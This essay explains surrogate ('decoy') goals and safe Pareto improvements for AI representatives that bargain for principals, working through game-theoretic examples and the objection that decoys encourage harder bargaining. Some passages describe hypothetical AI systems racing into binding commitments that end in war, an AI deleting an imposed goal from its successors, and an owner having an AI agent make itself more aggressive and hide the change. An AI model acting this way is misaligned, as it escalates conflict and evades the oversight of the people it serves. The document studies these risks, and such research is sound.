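# Whether decoy goals that absorb threats reduce the harm of conflict

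## How threats cause harm and what a decoy goal is meant to change

A decoy goal, or "surrogate goal" in the research literature, is an extra goal that someone adds to an agent (a person, organisation or AI system that pursues goals) so that others will aim their threats at it instead of at the things of real value. If this works, a threatener can carry out a threat without harming the people the agent acts for. Researchers in game theory and AI safety developed the idea, mostly for AI systems that bargain on behalf of a person or company, although the problem it addresses is much older than AI.

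### The two costs of a threat

A coercive threat has the form "do this, or I will harm you". The threatener makes the threat, and the target receives it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) distinguished threats from warnings by whether the speaker would want to carry out the act anyway. A shop that says it will cut its prices if a competitor does is giving a warning, because it is only reporting its own incentives. A driver who threatens to ram any car that does not give way, or a union that threatens a ruinous strike over a few cents, does not want to carry out the act for its own sake, before or after the other side decides.

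Such a threat can hurt the target in two ways. If the target gives in, it loses whatever the threatener demanded (a concession). If it refuses, the threatener may carry out the threat (an executed threat). With a concession, the threatener gains what the target loses. An executed threat is wasteful because the target suffers the harm, the threatener uses resources to inflict it, and neither gains anything.

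Decoy goals are meant to reduce only the waste that threats cause, as Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* states explicitly. An agent with a decoy may still give up resources under threat, and those resources may strengthen the extortionist. These problems need a separate remedy, which the target could use alongside the decoy.

### A game with two moves

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, reduces the situation to a small game. The target moves first and either concedes or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to execute the threat. Three outcomes are possible:

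| Outcome | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target concedes | −R | +R |
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener executes | −T | −C |

R is the size of the concession, T is the harm to the target if the threat is carried out, and C is the threatener's loss from carrying it out. T is larger than R, since otherwise the target would have no reason to give in.

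Suppose both sides know all these numbers and C is greater than zero. If the target refuses, the threatener gets 0 by doing nothing and loses C by carrying out the threat, so it does nothing. The target can work this out in advance, so it refuses.

Baumann replaces the fixed payoff −C with the threatener's overall payoff from carrying out the threat, including any effect on its reputation. Only the threatener knows this payoff, and it will carry out the threat if the payoff is zero or more. The target can only estimate the probability, P, that this will happen. The target loses P × T on average by refusing and R for certain by conceding, so it concedes when R is less than P × T.

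If the target loses R = 10 by conceding and T = 100 when a threat is carried out, the break-even chance is 0.10. At P = 0.08 the target refuses. It loses nothing in 92 of 100 encounters and 100 in each of the other 8, so its average loss is 8, which is less than the 10 it would lose by conceding. At P = 0.12 it would lose 12 on average by refusing, so it concedes and loses 10.

The threatener carries out threats only at the lower figure, P = 0.08, where the target takes a sensible gamble and sometimes loses badly. In its simplest form, a decoy goal is meant only to make the threatener's act harmless while both parties behave exactly as before. The average loss would then fall from 8 to 0 at P = 0.08 and stay at 10 at P = 0.12.

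A target that judges P correctly can always concede and lose 10, so its expected loss is never more than that, and a decoy can reduce it by at most a little under 10 per threat. Larger reductions are possible only outside this simple version of the game. The target might misjudge P: if it refuses because it believes P is 0.08 when P is really 0.5, it loses 50 on average. Or it might have committed itself to never conceding. The game also starts after the threat has been made, so it doesn't determine how many threats people make or how much they demand, and much of the dispute about decoy goals concerns those two quantities.

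### Why threats get executed at all

By the time a threatener carries out a threat, it has lost the chance of getting the concession it wanted. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, treated this as the threatener's central problem. Carrying out a threat is usually harmful to the threatener, even irrational, so threats are inherently implausible. Ellsberg listed four ways around this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it will lose if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear to be irrational, as he thought Hitler did by actually being irrational.

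A bank robbery in December 1958 shows that a threat may need little plausibility to work. In Tim Harford's account in InvestSMART, *The art of blackmail* (2013), an elderly woman set a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and passed the teller a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it in his face. Throwing it could only have lengthened her prison sentence, but the teller handed over the money. At a later hold-up the police found that her glass held tap water. The inequality above explains the teller's choice well enough. The money was the bank's, so R was close to zero for him, while T was an injury to his face, so even a tiny P was enough to make him give in. He was a representative, someone who bargains for another party, and he did not have the same reasons to give in as the bank, which was the principal, the party whose interests were at stake.

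Her threat was a bluff, but bluffs are part of the reason that real threats get carried out. A target who has been threatened with a few glasses of water may refuse to give in when the glass holds acid. The target can't find out which it is by asking, because every threatener has a motive to sound determined. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) makes the same argument about states. Fighting harms both sides, so under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both would prefer to war. States sometimes miss it because each has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904–05, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and the historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, thought deliberate Japanese secrecy may have been the reason. Fearon's other explanation is that a state may be unable to bind itself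 to keep a settlement, in which case nobody can trust the settlement even though both sides would prefer it to war.

A threatener who will face other targets, or the same one again, has a reason to carry out a threat even at a loss, because doing so makes later threats more believable. In Schelling's example, an insurance company's threat to sue over a car accident is more convincing than a private motorist's, because the company will deal with many more accidents and needs to avoid a reputation for backing down. For a threatener like that, the hidden number in Baumann's game may well be above zero.

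Threats can also go wrong when the threatener commits to carrying out the threat and the target commits to refusing, before either learns what the other has done. Schelling illustrates the problem with a society in which a certain oath makes any offer final. A buyer and a seller are haggling by post over a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The oath binds when the writer signs, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer has sworn to pay no more than $16,000, and the seller has meanwhile sworn to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though many prices would have suited them both. Schelling adds that both parties then have an interest in undoing their commitments but may still fail to, because each way of doing so leads to a different outcome and they disagree about which to choose.

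People who write about AI worry most about this last route to disaster. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some contested resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and find out too late that the shares add up to 120%. DiGiovanni doubts that it would be enough for each to promise to withdraw if the demands clash, because a system known to back down gives the other a reason to demand a great deal.

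*The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay on the same danger, describes a case in which neither party is greedy. Two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies without mercy, but they have slightly different mathematical definitions of a fair split. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments force them into war. The essay argues that people rarely manage lifelong vows of that kind, whereas a machine could make one by altering its code. It describes its claims as weakly held, and no one has observed such a war. But the mechanism is Schelling's, and it requires only two parties that can bind themselves faster than they can communicate.

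### The platinum sphere and the burnt money

In Baumann's original, deliberately absurd illustration, a woman wants money but cares more about staying alive, which leaves her open to the threat "pay me or I'll kill you". She therefore acquires a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. An extortionist who knows this can now say "pay me or I'll make the sphere". She may well pay, since she would now find the sphere horrendous. If she does not, the worst that happens is that someone makes an expensive sphere. The diameter is exact so that such spheres hardly ever turn up on their own, and the aversion should therefore not interfere with the rest of her life.

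*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example, closer to something a business might use. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A man has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. A rival announces that unless he retreats from the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. He instructs his agent to give as much weight to her burning $100 as to her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she follows through, she loses $100 but his business is unharmed.

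Here the man is the principal and his AI agent is the representative. His business is the original goal, the advertisements are an original threat, and burning money is a decoy threat. The rival's switch from the advertisements to burning money is deflection. In the game, T has dropped to zero for the principal, but the representative has to keep reacting as if it were still 100. If the representative didn't react to the burning money, the rival would have every reason to go back to the advertisements.

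### Why the proposal is about AI

People cannot choose to adopt a decoy goal, such as dreading a platinum sphere. Baumann wonders whether the fury some people feel when a flag or holy book is burned might be a kind of decoy, standing in for concern about the country or religion itself, but calls the comparison debatable and doubts that anyone chose it. Decoy goals are more promising for AI systems because designers help shape an AI's goals and could include a decoy from the start.

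AI systems might also be able to prove that they have a decoy goal. A decoy deflects threats only if the threatener believes it is real, and a target has an obvious motive to fake one. Baumann suggests that a threatener might one day run a faithful simulation of the other side's AI to see how it responds. DiGiovanni mentions representatives bound by instructions that outsiders can audit. Both ideas depend on what future systems will allow. The same openness would make it easier for AI systems to issue believable threats, which could increase the need for decoys.

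The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea of decoy goals to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did in 2016 at the center, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems. Baumann's 2017 post named them surrogate goals and was a runner-up for an AI alignment prize. Oesterheld later published a formal treatment under the broader heading of safe Pareto improvements. These are changes in how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise.

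Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently came to a similar idea. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes an AI that regards a piece of paper bearing a particular meaningless string of characters as the worst thing that could exist. Extortionists would threaten it with the paper. The goal would also help if an error made the AI pursue what it was built to avoid, because the AI would then fill the universe with slips of paper instead of suffering. Yudkowsky rejected the device in the same article because the AI would have reason to delete such a goal from its successors.

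Supporters of decoy goals, including Oesterheld and Baumann, argue that a well-designed decoy can make executed threats harmless while leaving each side's bargaining position roughly unchanged. Critics reply that people who no longer fear that threats will be carried out will bargain harder. This is a case of moral hazard, which means taking more risk because a bad outcome would now harm you less or harm someone else instead. Critics also argue that threateners who expect this will not accept the decoy. Others would rather prevent threats, either by committing never to concede or, as Yudkowsky prefers, by building AI systems that contain no description of the worst outcomes.

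## The case for decoy goals

Ideally, a decoy goal changes only the damage an executed threat does. Baumann works out what this requires using the example of Alice, the woman who dreads a platinum sphere, and Bob, an extortionist.

### What the decoy has to be like

An agent with a new goal will normally spend effort on it, and that effort is wasted by the standards of its old goals. If Alice came to dread scratched cars, she might spend her time guarding car parks. If she dreaded platinum spheres of one exact size instead, she would not need to spend such effort, because those spheres are so rare. Baumann suggests making the object even rarer by specifying its temperature or giving it a complicated, irregular shape.

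He thinks a dormant goal would be more elegant. Alice would mind a sphere only if somebody made it to carry out a threat. But she would then need to recognise threats, which can look a lot like ordinary trade. A supplier who says he will stop deliveries unless he gets a higher price could be doing either. Bob also may not believe in a goal that never affects Alice's behaviour, because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, people infer what others care about from what they do.

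The decoy must also be separate from the original goal. If Alice had chosen "prevent murder" as her decoy, Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. The sphere avoids this overlap, but Bob might still threaten to make the sphere and kill her as well, if he wants the biggest possible threat. Caring more about the sphere than about her life wouldn't help Alice, because both together are still worse for her than either alone. Baumann's solution is to let the decoy scale. If Alice's horror grows without limit as the sphere gets bigger, a threatener who wants higher stakes can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening her life.

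Bob may prefer to threaten Alice's life because that also puts pressure on her relatives, who might pay to save her, while a threat to make a sphere frightens only Alice. The relatives could adopt decoys too, with similar decoys for similar goals, so that a decoy threat would put pressure on the same people as the threat it replaces. Baumann admits that this would be hard to coordinate. Individuals might also gain by cheating, for instance by picking an unusual decoy that few threateners bother with.

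### The decoy in the basic game

In the basic threat game, with R = 10 and T = 100, a representative that treats harm to the decoy as a loss of 100 concedes in the same cases as before, when P is above 0.10. The principal could also overrule its representative, which changes the losses again:

| | P = 0.08 | P = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| No decoy | Refuses, average loss 8 | Concedes, loss 10 |
| Decoy, and the representative takes it seriously | Refuses, loss 0 | Concedes, loss 10 |
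| Decoy, but the principal overrules the representative | Refuses, loss 0 | Refuses, loss 0 |

At P = 0.12 the representative pays 10 to prevent something that would have hurt nobody. The principal will be tempted to tell the representative to refuse, which would save the 10. But a threatener who expects this will threaten the original goal instead, which puts the principal back in the top row of the table. The decoy therefore works only as long as the principal lets the representative pay.

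The two kinds of threat must also be about equally attractive to the threatener, a property Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. His example of a decoy that lacks it is a sphere that Bob can make legally, whereas killing Alice would be a crime. Suppose Bob would carry out a death threat with probability 0.08 but would make the sphere with probability 0.12. Alice would refuse a death threat and lose 8 on average, but she concedes to the sphere threat and loses 10, so the decoy leaves her worse off. If the two probabilities were reversed, she would concede to a death threat but not to a sphere threat, so Bob would ignore the decoy.

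Baumann thinks it is risky to err on the side of a decoy that makes threats less profitable, because threateners who lose out have a reason to punish anyone who adopts one, to discourage others. The punishment would target the original goal, since an agent still deciding whether to adopt a decoy cares only about that goal. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and he allows that hostile measures, such as a firm commitment never to give in, may prove valuable. He suggests adopting a neutral decoy first, so that it can absorb any punishment for the hostile measures that follow.

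Neutrality is hard to maintain. Better mining could make platinum spheres cheap, other industries might use up the platinum, and threateners may differ in what they find easy. Baumann therefore recommends a decoy that becomes easier or harder to attack as the original goal does, or a rule that picks a suitable decoy for each set of circumstances. Burning $100 instead of spending it on hostile advertisements comes close, because the threatener gives up $100 either way. Neutrality is harder to achieve when threateners have private information about how hard threats are for them to carry out.

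DiGiovanni restates the requirement as a rule about concessions, which an agent could follow without acquiring any new desire. The target should be just as likely to give in to a decoy threat as to an equally credible original threat that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. The threatener then prefers the decoy because it is slightly better off whenever it has to follow through, and the target escapes the harm. Neither has a reason to change its demands, except that the threatener might ask for very slightly more. If the threatener isn't sure that the target will keep to the rule, the target can make the decoy more advantageous to the threatener to make up for the risk.

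Supporters can also cite Baumann's conclusion that a decoy nobody believes in leaves Alice no worse off than having none. If Bob thinks the sphere is a ruse, he threatens her life instead, and she responds as she would have without the decoy, because she still wants to live. Baumann also sketches a bolder version, in which the agent dreads something that would be good by its original goals, so a threatener who followed through would benefit it by those goals. He considers this variant particularly brittle.

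### Two countries and a desert

Alice has nothing to threaten Bob with, but in many disputes either side can hurt the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, worked out a version of the idea for such cases. In their example, geologists have found oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each parliament appoints a representative, who has four options: demand the desert with a military (DM), refrain but keep a military for defence (RM), demand the desert by sending only the country's leader (DL), or refrain without a military (RL). Each cell below gives Aliceland's payoff first and Bobbesia's second.

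| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | DM | RM | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM** (armed) | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RM** (armed) | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DL** (unarmed) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** (unarmed) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An unarmed country does terribly against an armed one. RM has a higher payoff than DL or RL whatever the other country does, so no competent representative will go unarmed. That leaves the four cells at the top left. Each country would like to demand the desert while the other refrains, but the payoffs don't determine which of them should give way. Even two brilliant strategists could both demand it and end up in a war in which each country loses 5.

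The parliaments can do better by changing their representatives' instructions. They forbid them to raise an army, and they tell them to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. One way to arrange this would be to pay the representatives according to the following table:

| Aliceland's representative ↓ / Bobbesia's → | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

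A clash between the leaders serves the same purpose as the platinum sphere. If both leaders demand the desert, there are no armies to fight over it, and the clash is actually worth (1, 1) to the two countries, as the first table shows. The representatives still lose 5 each, so they try as hard to avoid it as they would have tried to avoid a war.

The size of the gain depends on how the representatives play. If each demands the desert one time in six, neither can do better by changing its own odds. War would then break out one time in 36, and each country's average payoff would be 5/6. Under the new instructions the representatives clash just as often, but the average payoff rises to 1. But the parliaments can agree to the change without any opinion on how often their representatives would clash.

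### The definition and the proof

Write Γ for the original game and Γˢ for the game under the changed instructions. Π(Γ) is the outcome that the representatives reach when they play Γ, and u is what an outcome is really worth to the principals. Oesterheld and Conitzer define Γˢ as a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every principal,

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

A change that helps everyone only on average does not qualify. The improvement is strict if at least one principal also has some chance of ending up better off.

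To prove that particular changes meet this definition, they make two assumptions about the representatives:

- Representatives never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, and removing such options from the game does not change how they play.
- Representatives play two games in the same way if the games have the same payoffs and differ only in what the options are called. Game theorists call such games isomorphic.

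In the desert dispute, the representatives would consider only the armed options, so they play the original game as if it had just the four cells at the top left. Those cells contain the same numbers as the second table, with DM in place of DL and RM in place of RL. A representative who would have sent an army to demand the desert therefore sends a leader to demand it, and one who would have refrained still refrains. Three of the four possible outcomes have the same payoffs as before. The fourth, war at (−5, −5), becomes a clash with actual payoffs of (1, 1). So neither country can lose by the change, and both gain if there would have been a war.

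The assumption about inferior options is standard in game theory, but Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that it becomes implausible if the representatives can make their own commitments, delegate the decision again or play the game repeatedly. This is a serious restriction because supporters worry most about AI systems that can make such commitments.

The assumption about isomorphic games is more open to dispute. In a longer draft of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an objection based on Schelling's focal points, which are options that people settle on because their name or setting makes them stand out. Human negotiators might well bluster more when the worst that can happen is a row between politicians, even if their pay gives them no reason to. They reply that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game, in which case the two games are not really the same.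 This reply preserves the theorem, but it leaves open whether actual representatives would treat a clash of leaders as they would have treated a war, which still has to be tested.

The proof also compares the new instructions only with the original ones. A third set might suit one of the parties better than either. Aliceland, for example, might prefer its representative to fear the harmless clash a little less than a war. Oesterheld identified this limitation as a gap in the justification for decoy goals, and DiGiovanni also discusses it.

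### Why neither side would break the agreement alone

The instructions have to be conditional, because if Aliceland simply disarms its representative, Bobbesia could still send an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer borrow the method from research on computer programs that can read one another's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", neither gains by submitting something else.

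In the desert dispute, each parliament tells its representative to play the changed game if the other side's instructions match, and otherwise to play DM. A country that submits different instructions faces an army that demands the desert, and can get at most 0. If it keeps to the agreement, it gets 2, 1 or 0. Neither country can gain by changing its instructions alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can arise in this way, provided that the original game gives each principal at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. The parties must be able to see each other's instructions and rely on them. A joint contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed would also work.

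Conditional instructions can turn a great many agreements into equilibria, so this result is less impressive than it may sound. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, stress that the hard part is getting the parties to settle on one. If each country expects the other to back down, each expects a payoff of 2, and no fixed division of the desert will satisfy both. They may also exaggerate their confidence to get better terms. The changed game avoids this problem because each country can keep its optimistic forecast. If Aliceland expected to win the desert in the original game, it should expect to win it in the changed one.

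Sometimes one party can make the change alone. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer's longer draft, two owners each deploy a robot. The robots share a resource and choose between two projects. The first robot always does better by stealing from the shared resource, so the second imposes tight controls, which slow both down. The first owner can forbid her robot to steal and have it value each honest outcome as it would have valued the matching outcome with theft and controls. The second robot then no longer needs the controls and drops them. The robots choose the same projects as they would have otherwise, and each owner's payoff rises by at least 1 in all four possible cases.

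With that much power to commit, the first owner could instead order her robot to work on the project she prefers and leave the other robot to adapt. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may resist a manoeuvre that leaves it worse off, out of pride or to protect its reputation. It has much less reason to resist a change that benefits it too.

### Settling a dispute with a token game

The parliaments in the desert dispute need representatives who really fear a harmless event, and each has to convince the other that its representative does. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked for improvements that do not depend on anyone's inner workings. They wanted promises that an observer could check afterwards from the parties' actions alone, so that a court or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce them.

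In their example, melting ice has opened up a sea passage between two countries. Each country can claim the whole passage or only the disputed part, and can press its claim with its navy or with a diplomatic announcement. A country that claims the whole passage on its own provokes international outrage and does badly. Both therefore claim only the disputed part and choose between using the navy and making an announcement.

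Instead of acting straight away, the countries can play a token game. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their papers together. The words have no effect in themselves, but the countries have agreed in advance what they will actually do for each combination, in some cases after drawing lots. The payoffs are:

| Choices | Played directly | Token game |
|---|---|---|
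| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First chooses navy, second chooses announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First chooses announcement, second chooses navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The improvement comes from claiming the whole passage, which neither country would dare to do alone. If the first country writes "navy" and the second writes "announcement", both claim the whole passage and draw lots to decide which one sends its navy and takes control. The first country wins with probability 2/3. The winner gets 8 and the loser gets −1, so the first country averages 5 and the second averages 2.

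Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its rule gives −4.) Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number and adding a constant does not change the strategic choice. The countries should therefore write down whatever they would otherwise have done, and neither can end up with a lower expected payoff. A fixed deal might not have been possible, because each country may expect to get nearly 5 and the most they can get between them is 7.

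Token games have a drawback that decoys avoid. To produce the −4, the countries have to fight a real naval war half the time after both have written "navy". The people choosing the words bear the consequences, and they would write "navy" more often if a clash did them little harm. A representative with a decoy can fear something harmless, so its principal doesn't have to fight any part of the war. This difference matters in the desert dispute, where the outcomes (2, 0) and (0, 2) cannot be improved for one country without hurting the other. Any token game there has to leave each country's payoffs of 2 and 0 unchanged. A rule that multiplies payoffs by one constant and adds another can only do this by leaving every payoff unchanged, including the −5 for war, so no token game of this basic kind can help the two countries.

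In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld get round this by bringing in an outside buyer, who is the only one who has to estimate any probabilities. In the desert dispute, the countries would agree never to fight and, if both write "demand", to each pay 6 to whoever holds a certain security. A clash then leaves each country with 1 − 6 = −5, which is as bad as a war. They sell the security before they play. A buyer who puts the chance of a clash at one in 36 would pay up to 12 × 1/36 = 1/3. At that price, each country would keep 1/6 whatever happened. If the buyer's estimate is right, each country averages 1, the same as with the decoy.

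The buyer must have no influence on how the countries play, and the price must stay secret until afterwards so that they learn nothing from it. Money must also be able to replace war, which is a harder condition to meet. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the parties can transfer value without loss and never run out of it, but a real government would have to hand over a sum as painful as a military defeat.

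They also tested several methods on computer-generated two-player games with random payoffs, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments between the players offered improvements substantially more often than earlier methods, including changing the representatives' goals, and the average gains were larger. Randomly generated games are a poor guide to how often real disputes have the right structure, but the result suggests that the worked examples are not rare exceptions.

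### Why supporters think the approach is robust

Many proposals for avoiding conflict depend on the parties accepting some standard of fairness. Economists have devised several formulas for dividing a disputed good, and these often give different answers, so two negotiators who are both committed to fairness can still clash over which formula to use. DiGiovanni argues that even advanced AI systems might fail to agree on one. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require such agreement. Whichever country would have got the oil, Aliceland or Bobbesia, still gets it, so nobody has to decide which one deserves it.

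A well-designed decoy also leaves bargaining unchanged, because the representative makes the same demands and the same concessions as before. DiGiovanni explains that attempts to reduce conflict can backfire by leading a party to demand less, which lets others exploit it, or to demand more, which makes its demands more likely to conflict with theirs. A related proposal also avoids both problems by having the parties bargain as usual and, if the talks fail, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

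Agreement on a decoy should therefore be easier to reach than agreement on the dispute itself. A country loses nothing by accepting a decoy, whether it is sure of winning, expects to lose or has no idea what will happen. In other games, several safe improvements may favour different parties, who might then quarrel over which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a party can accept whichever one the other side proposes and, in many cases, still gain.

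DiGiovanni claims only that decoys preserve bargaining power if all else is equal, including the demands each party would have made without the decoy. But a government that knows a clash will be harmless may decide, long before negotiations start, to demand more.

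## The objection that decoys make people bargain harder

The proof by Oesterheld and Conitzer assumes that the representatives of Aliceland and Bobbesia play the changed game as they would have played the original. But the parliaments choose those representatives, and they may choose tougher ones if they know a clash will do no damage.

Vojta Kovarik made this the main objection in a 2021 article. He accepts the proof but argues that it needs the further assumption that, outside the dispute itself, everyone acts as if nobody had ever thought of decoys. In his example, several people have sent out representatives whom they can no longer influence. A fairy nobody knew about then offers these people a magical contract that replaces some of the bad outcomes with ones that are better for everyone. They can only gain by signing, but if they had known about the fairy earlier, they might have sent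 different representatives.

Kovarik describes several ways decoys could lead to harder bargaining. An owner could tell her AI agent to make itself more aggressive and to leave no trace of the change. She could also adopt decoys for all her agents in good faith and years later, perhaps without noticing, start to favour the ones that bargain hard, because failed talks no longer do her much harm. Even if nobody intends the change, aggressive agents will spread once conflict does little harm, provided that agents differ at random and owners keep the ones that bring in the most.

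### The caravan and the bandits

Kovarik works through the objection using the example of a merchant's caravan and some bandits. The caravan carries $10 of profit, and each side normally spends $1 on food. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they forage instead of buying food, so the caravan ends up with 9 and the bandits with 0. If they ambush it with real weapons and the caravan gives in, the commotion ruins $2 worth of goods. The two sides split the remaining $8, and each has 3 left after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides, leaving each with −2.

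Kovarik assumes that bandits normally attack and caravans normally give in. The game also has equilibria in which the bandits stay away. If caravans resist at least three times in five, an ambush earns the bandits at most 3 × 2/5 − 2 × 3/5 = 0 on average, so they do at least as well by foraging. He sets this case aside because there would be little point in being a bandit.

The decoy here is a water gun. Normally no bandit would bring one, since the caravan would ignore it and the bandits would give up a day's foraging for nothing. Suppose the caravan commits to treating water guns like real weapons. If it gives in to one, no goods are lost, so the two sides split the full $10 and each keeps $4 after food. If it resists, the bandits squirt some water, the caravan keeps $9, and the bandits lose the $1 they spent on food.

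The merchant decides what to tell the caravan, and the bandit leader decides which weapons to bring. The merchant's payoff comes first:

| Merchant's instruction ↓ / Bandits' choice → | Real weapons | Mock weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Each outcome with mock weapons is better for both sides than the outcome to its left, so the change meets the definition of a safe Pareto improvement. If the merchant's instruction stays the same, both sides gain.

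But the merchant has a reason to change it. The bandit leader does better with mock weapons whatever the merchant has decided. They bring him 4 instead of 3 if the caravan gives in, and −1 instead of −2 if it resists. The merchant can work this out, so he considers only the right-hand column, where the bandits use mock weapons. He gets 4 there by giving in and 9 by resisting, so he tells the caravan to resist. Mock weapons and resistance form the game's only equilibrium, because from any other cell at least one side would gain by changing its choice.

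The bandits used to make 3 per ambush and now lose 1. The caravan is unharmed, and for the merchant the decoy has worked better than its supporters promised. But a decoy works only if threateners use it, and these bandits would be better off if it didn't exist.

### What happens when the threatener can leave

Bandits who lose money on every ambush will look for other work. Kovarik therefore lets both sides leave. The bandits can become farmers, which earns them 1, and the merchant can give up the route, which leaves him with 0. In a second version of the story the armed men are rangers, who keep the forest clear of monsters. The last two columns of this table are alternatives, one for each version:

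| Merchant ↓ / Armed men → | Real weapons | Mock weapons | Bandits leave | Rangers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Give up the route** | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Before anyone thought of water guns, banditry gave the bandits 3 and farming would have given them 1, so they remained bandits. Once caravans resist, banditry gives them −1, so they take up farming and the merchant gets 9. Most people would welcome this result, although the former bandits are worse off than before.

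The rangers also earn 3 at first and leave for the same reason. A caravan that sets out without them has to face the monsters, and the merchant gets −1. He does better to stay at home, so he ends up with 0 and the rangers with 1, down from 3 each. Kovarik's other example is an investor who would have built a toll bridge. He asks whether a decoy could take the harm out of bad threats without weakening useful ones, such as those behind taxes and policing, but leaves the question open.

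### Where the objection applies

Kovarik also considers a large population in which merchants and bands of bandits meet at random, and the more profitable strategies spread. If a share r of caravans resist, a band earns 3 − 5r on average with real weapons and 4 − 5r with mock ones. Mock weapons always earn 1 more, so they spread. Once more than half the bands carry them, a caravan that always resists earns more than one that always gives in. When more than three fifths of caravans resist, bands earn more from farming than from even a mock ambush. The population will reach the same result if merchants simply copy their most successful competitors, without anyone reasoning about equilibria.

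The outcome is different if the merchant can see, or reliably predict, which weapons the bandits will bring before he gives his instructions. He will give in to real weapons, which leaves the bandits with 3, and resist mock ones, which leaves them with −1. The bandits therefore keep their real weapons and refuse the decoy. The same happens if they can publicly commit in advance to bringing real weapons. Supporters expect AI systems to be unusually good at showing each other their plans and making binding commitments, but in this game the decoy goes unused if the threatener can do either.

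The proposal works better when the same parties meet repeatedly. The bandits can carry water guns as long as caravans give in to them, and go back to real weapons if caravans start to resist. Both sides could then keep getting 4 without the bandits ever having to go back to real weapons. However, repeated games can have many other outcomes, and this one is fragile. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the article with Kovarik, pointed out that a single caravan ignoring the rule may be enough to make the bandits return to real guns.

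Kovarik also mentions two possible remedies. The merchant could commit not to change his instructions for a certain period, or he could compensate the bandits. With mock weapons and a caravan that resists, the merchant has 9 and the bandits have −1, so any payment between 4 and 6 would leave both better off than the 3 each had originally. But they would have to agree on the amount. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage of decoy goals in that nobody has to calculate such a payment, which depends on what each side expects would happen without it.

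### Lawyers who are paid by the mock outcome

Oesterheld answered that he had long known about the problem and agreed that it can be serious. For example, he might plan to hand his affairs to an AI system with a decoy in twenty years. If he makes many decisions differently until then because he is counting on the decoy, including decisions about how to train his AI systems, the bargaining will change. But he thinks it is not hard to find situations in which the assumption that the decoy leaves bargaining unchanged holds well enough. DiGiovanni cites Oesterheld's admission together with Kovarik's article and accepts that agents may raise their demands in advance.

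In his example, two parties to a dispute each send a lawyer to negotiate. They sign a contract to pay the lawyers only in proportion to the payoffs of the mock game, in which a harmless clash counts as a disaster. Even if the lawyers know the clash is harmless, they lose money if it happens, so they try to avoid it. A client can beg his lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer has a financial reason to ignore him.

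The caravan game shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose the merchant hires a negotiator whose pay follows the real-weapons column, even though the bandits will bring water guns. The negotiator gets 3 for giving in and −2 for resisting. If he resisted, the merchant would gain 5 (9 instead of 4), but the negotiator would lose 5, and the contract forbids the merchant to compensate him. So the negotiator gives in.

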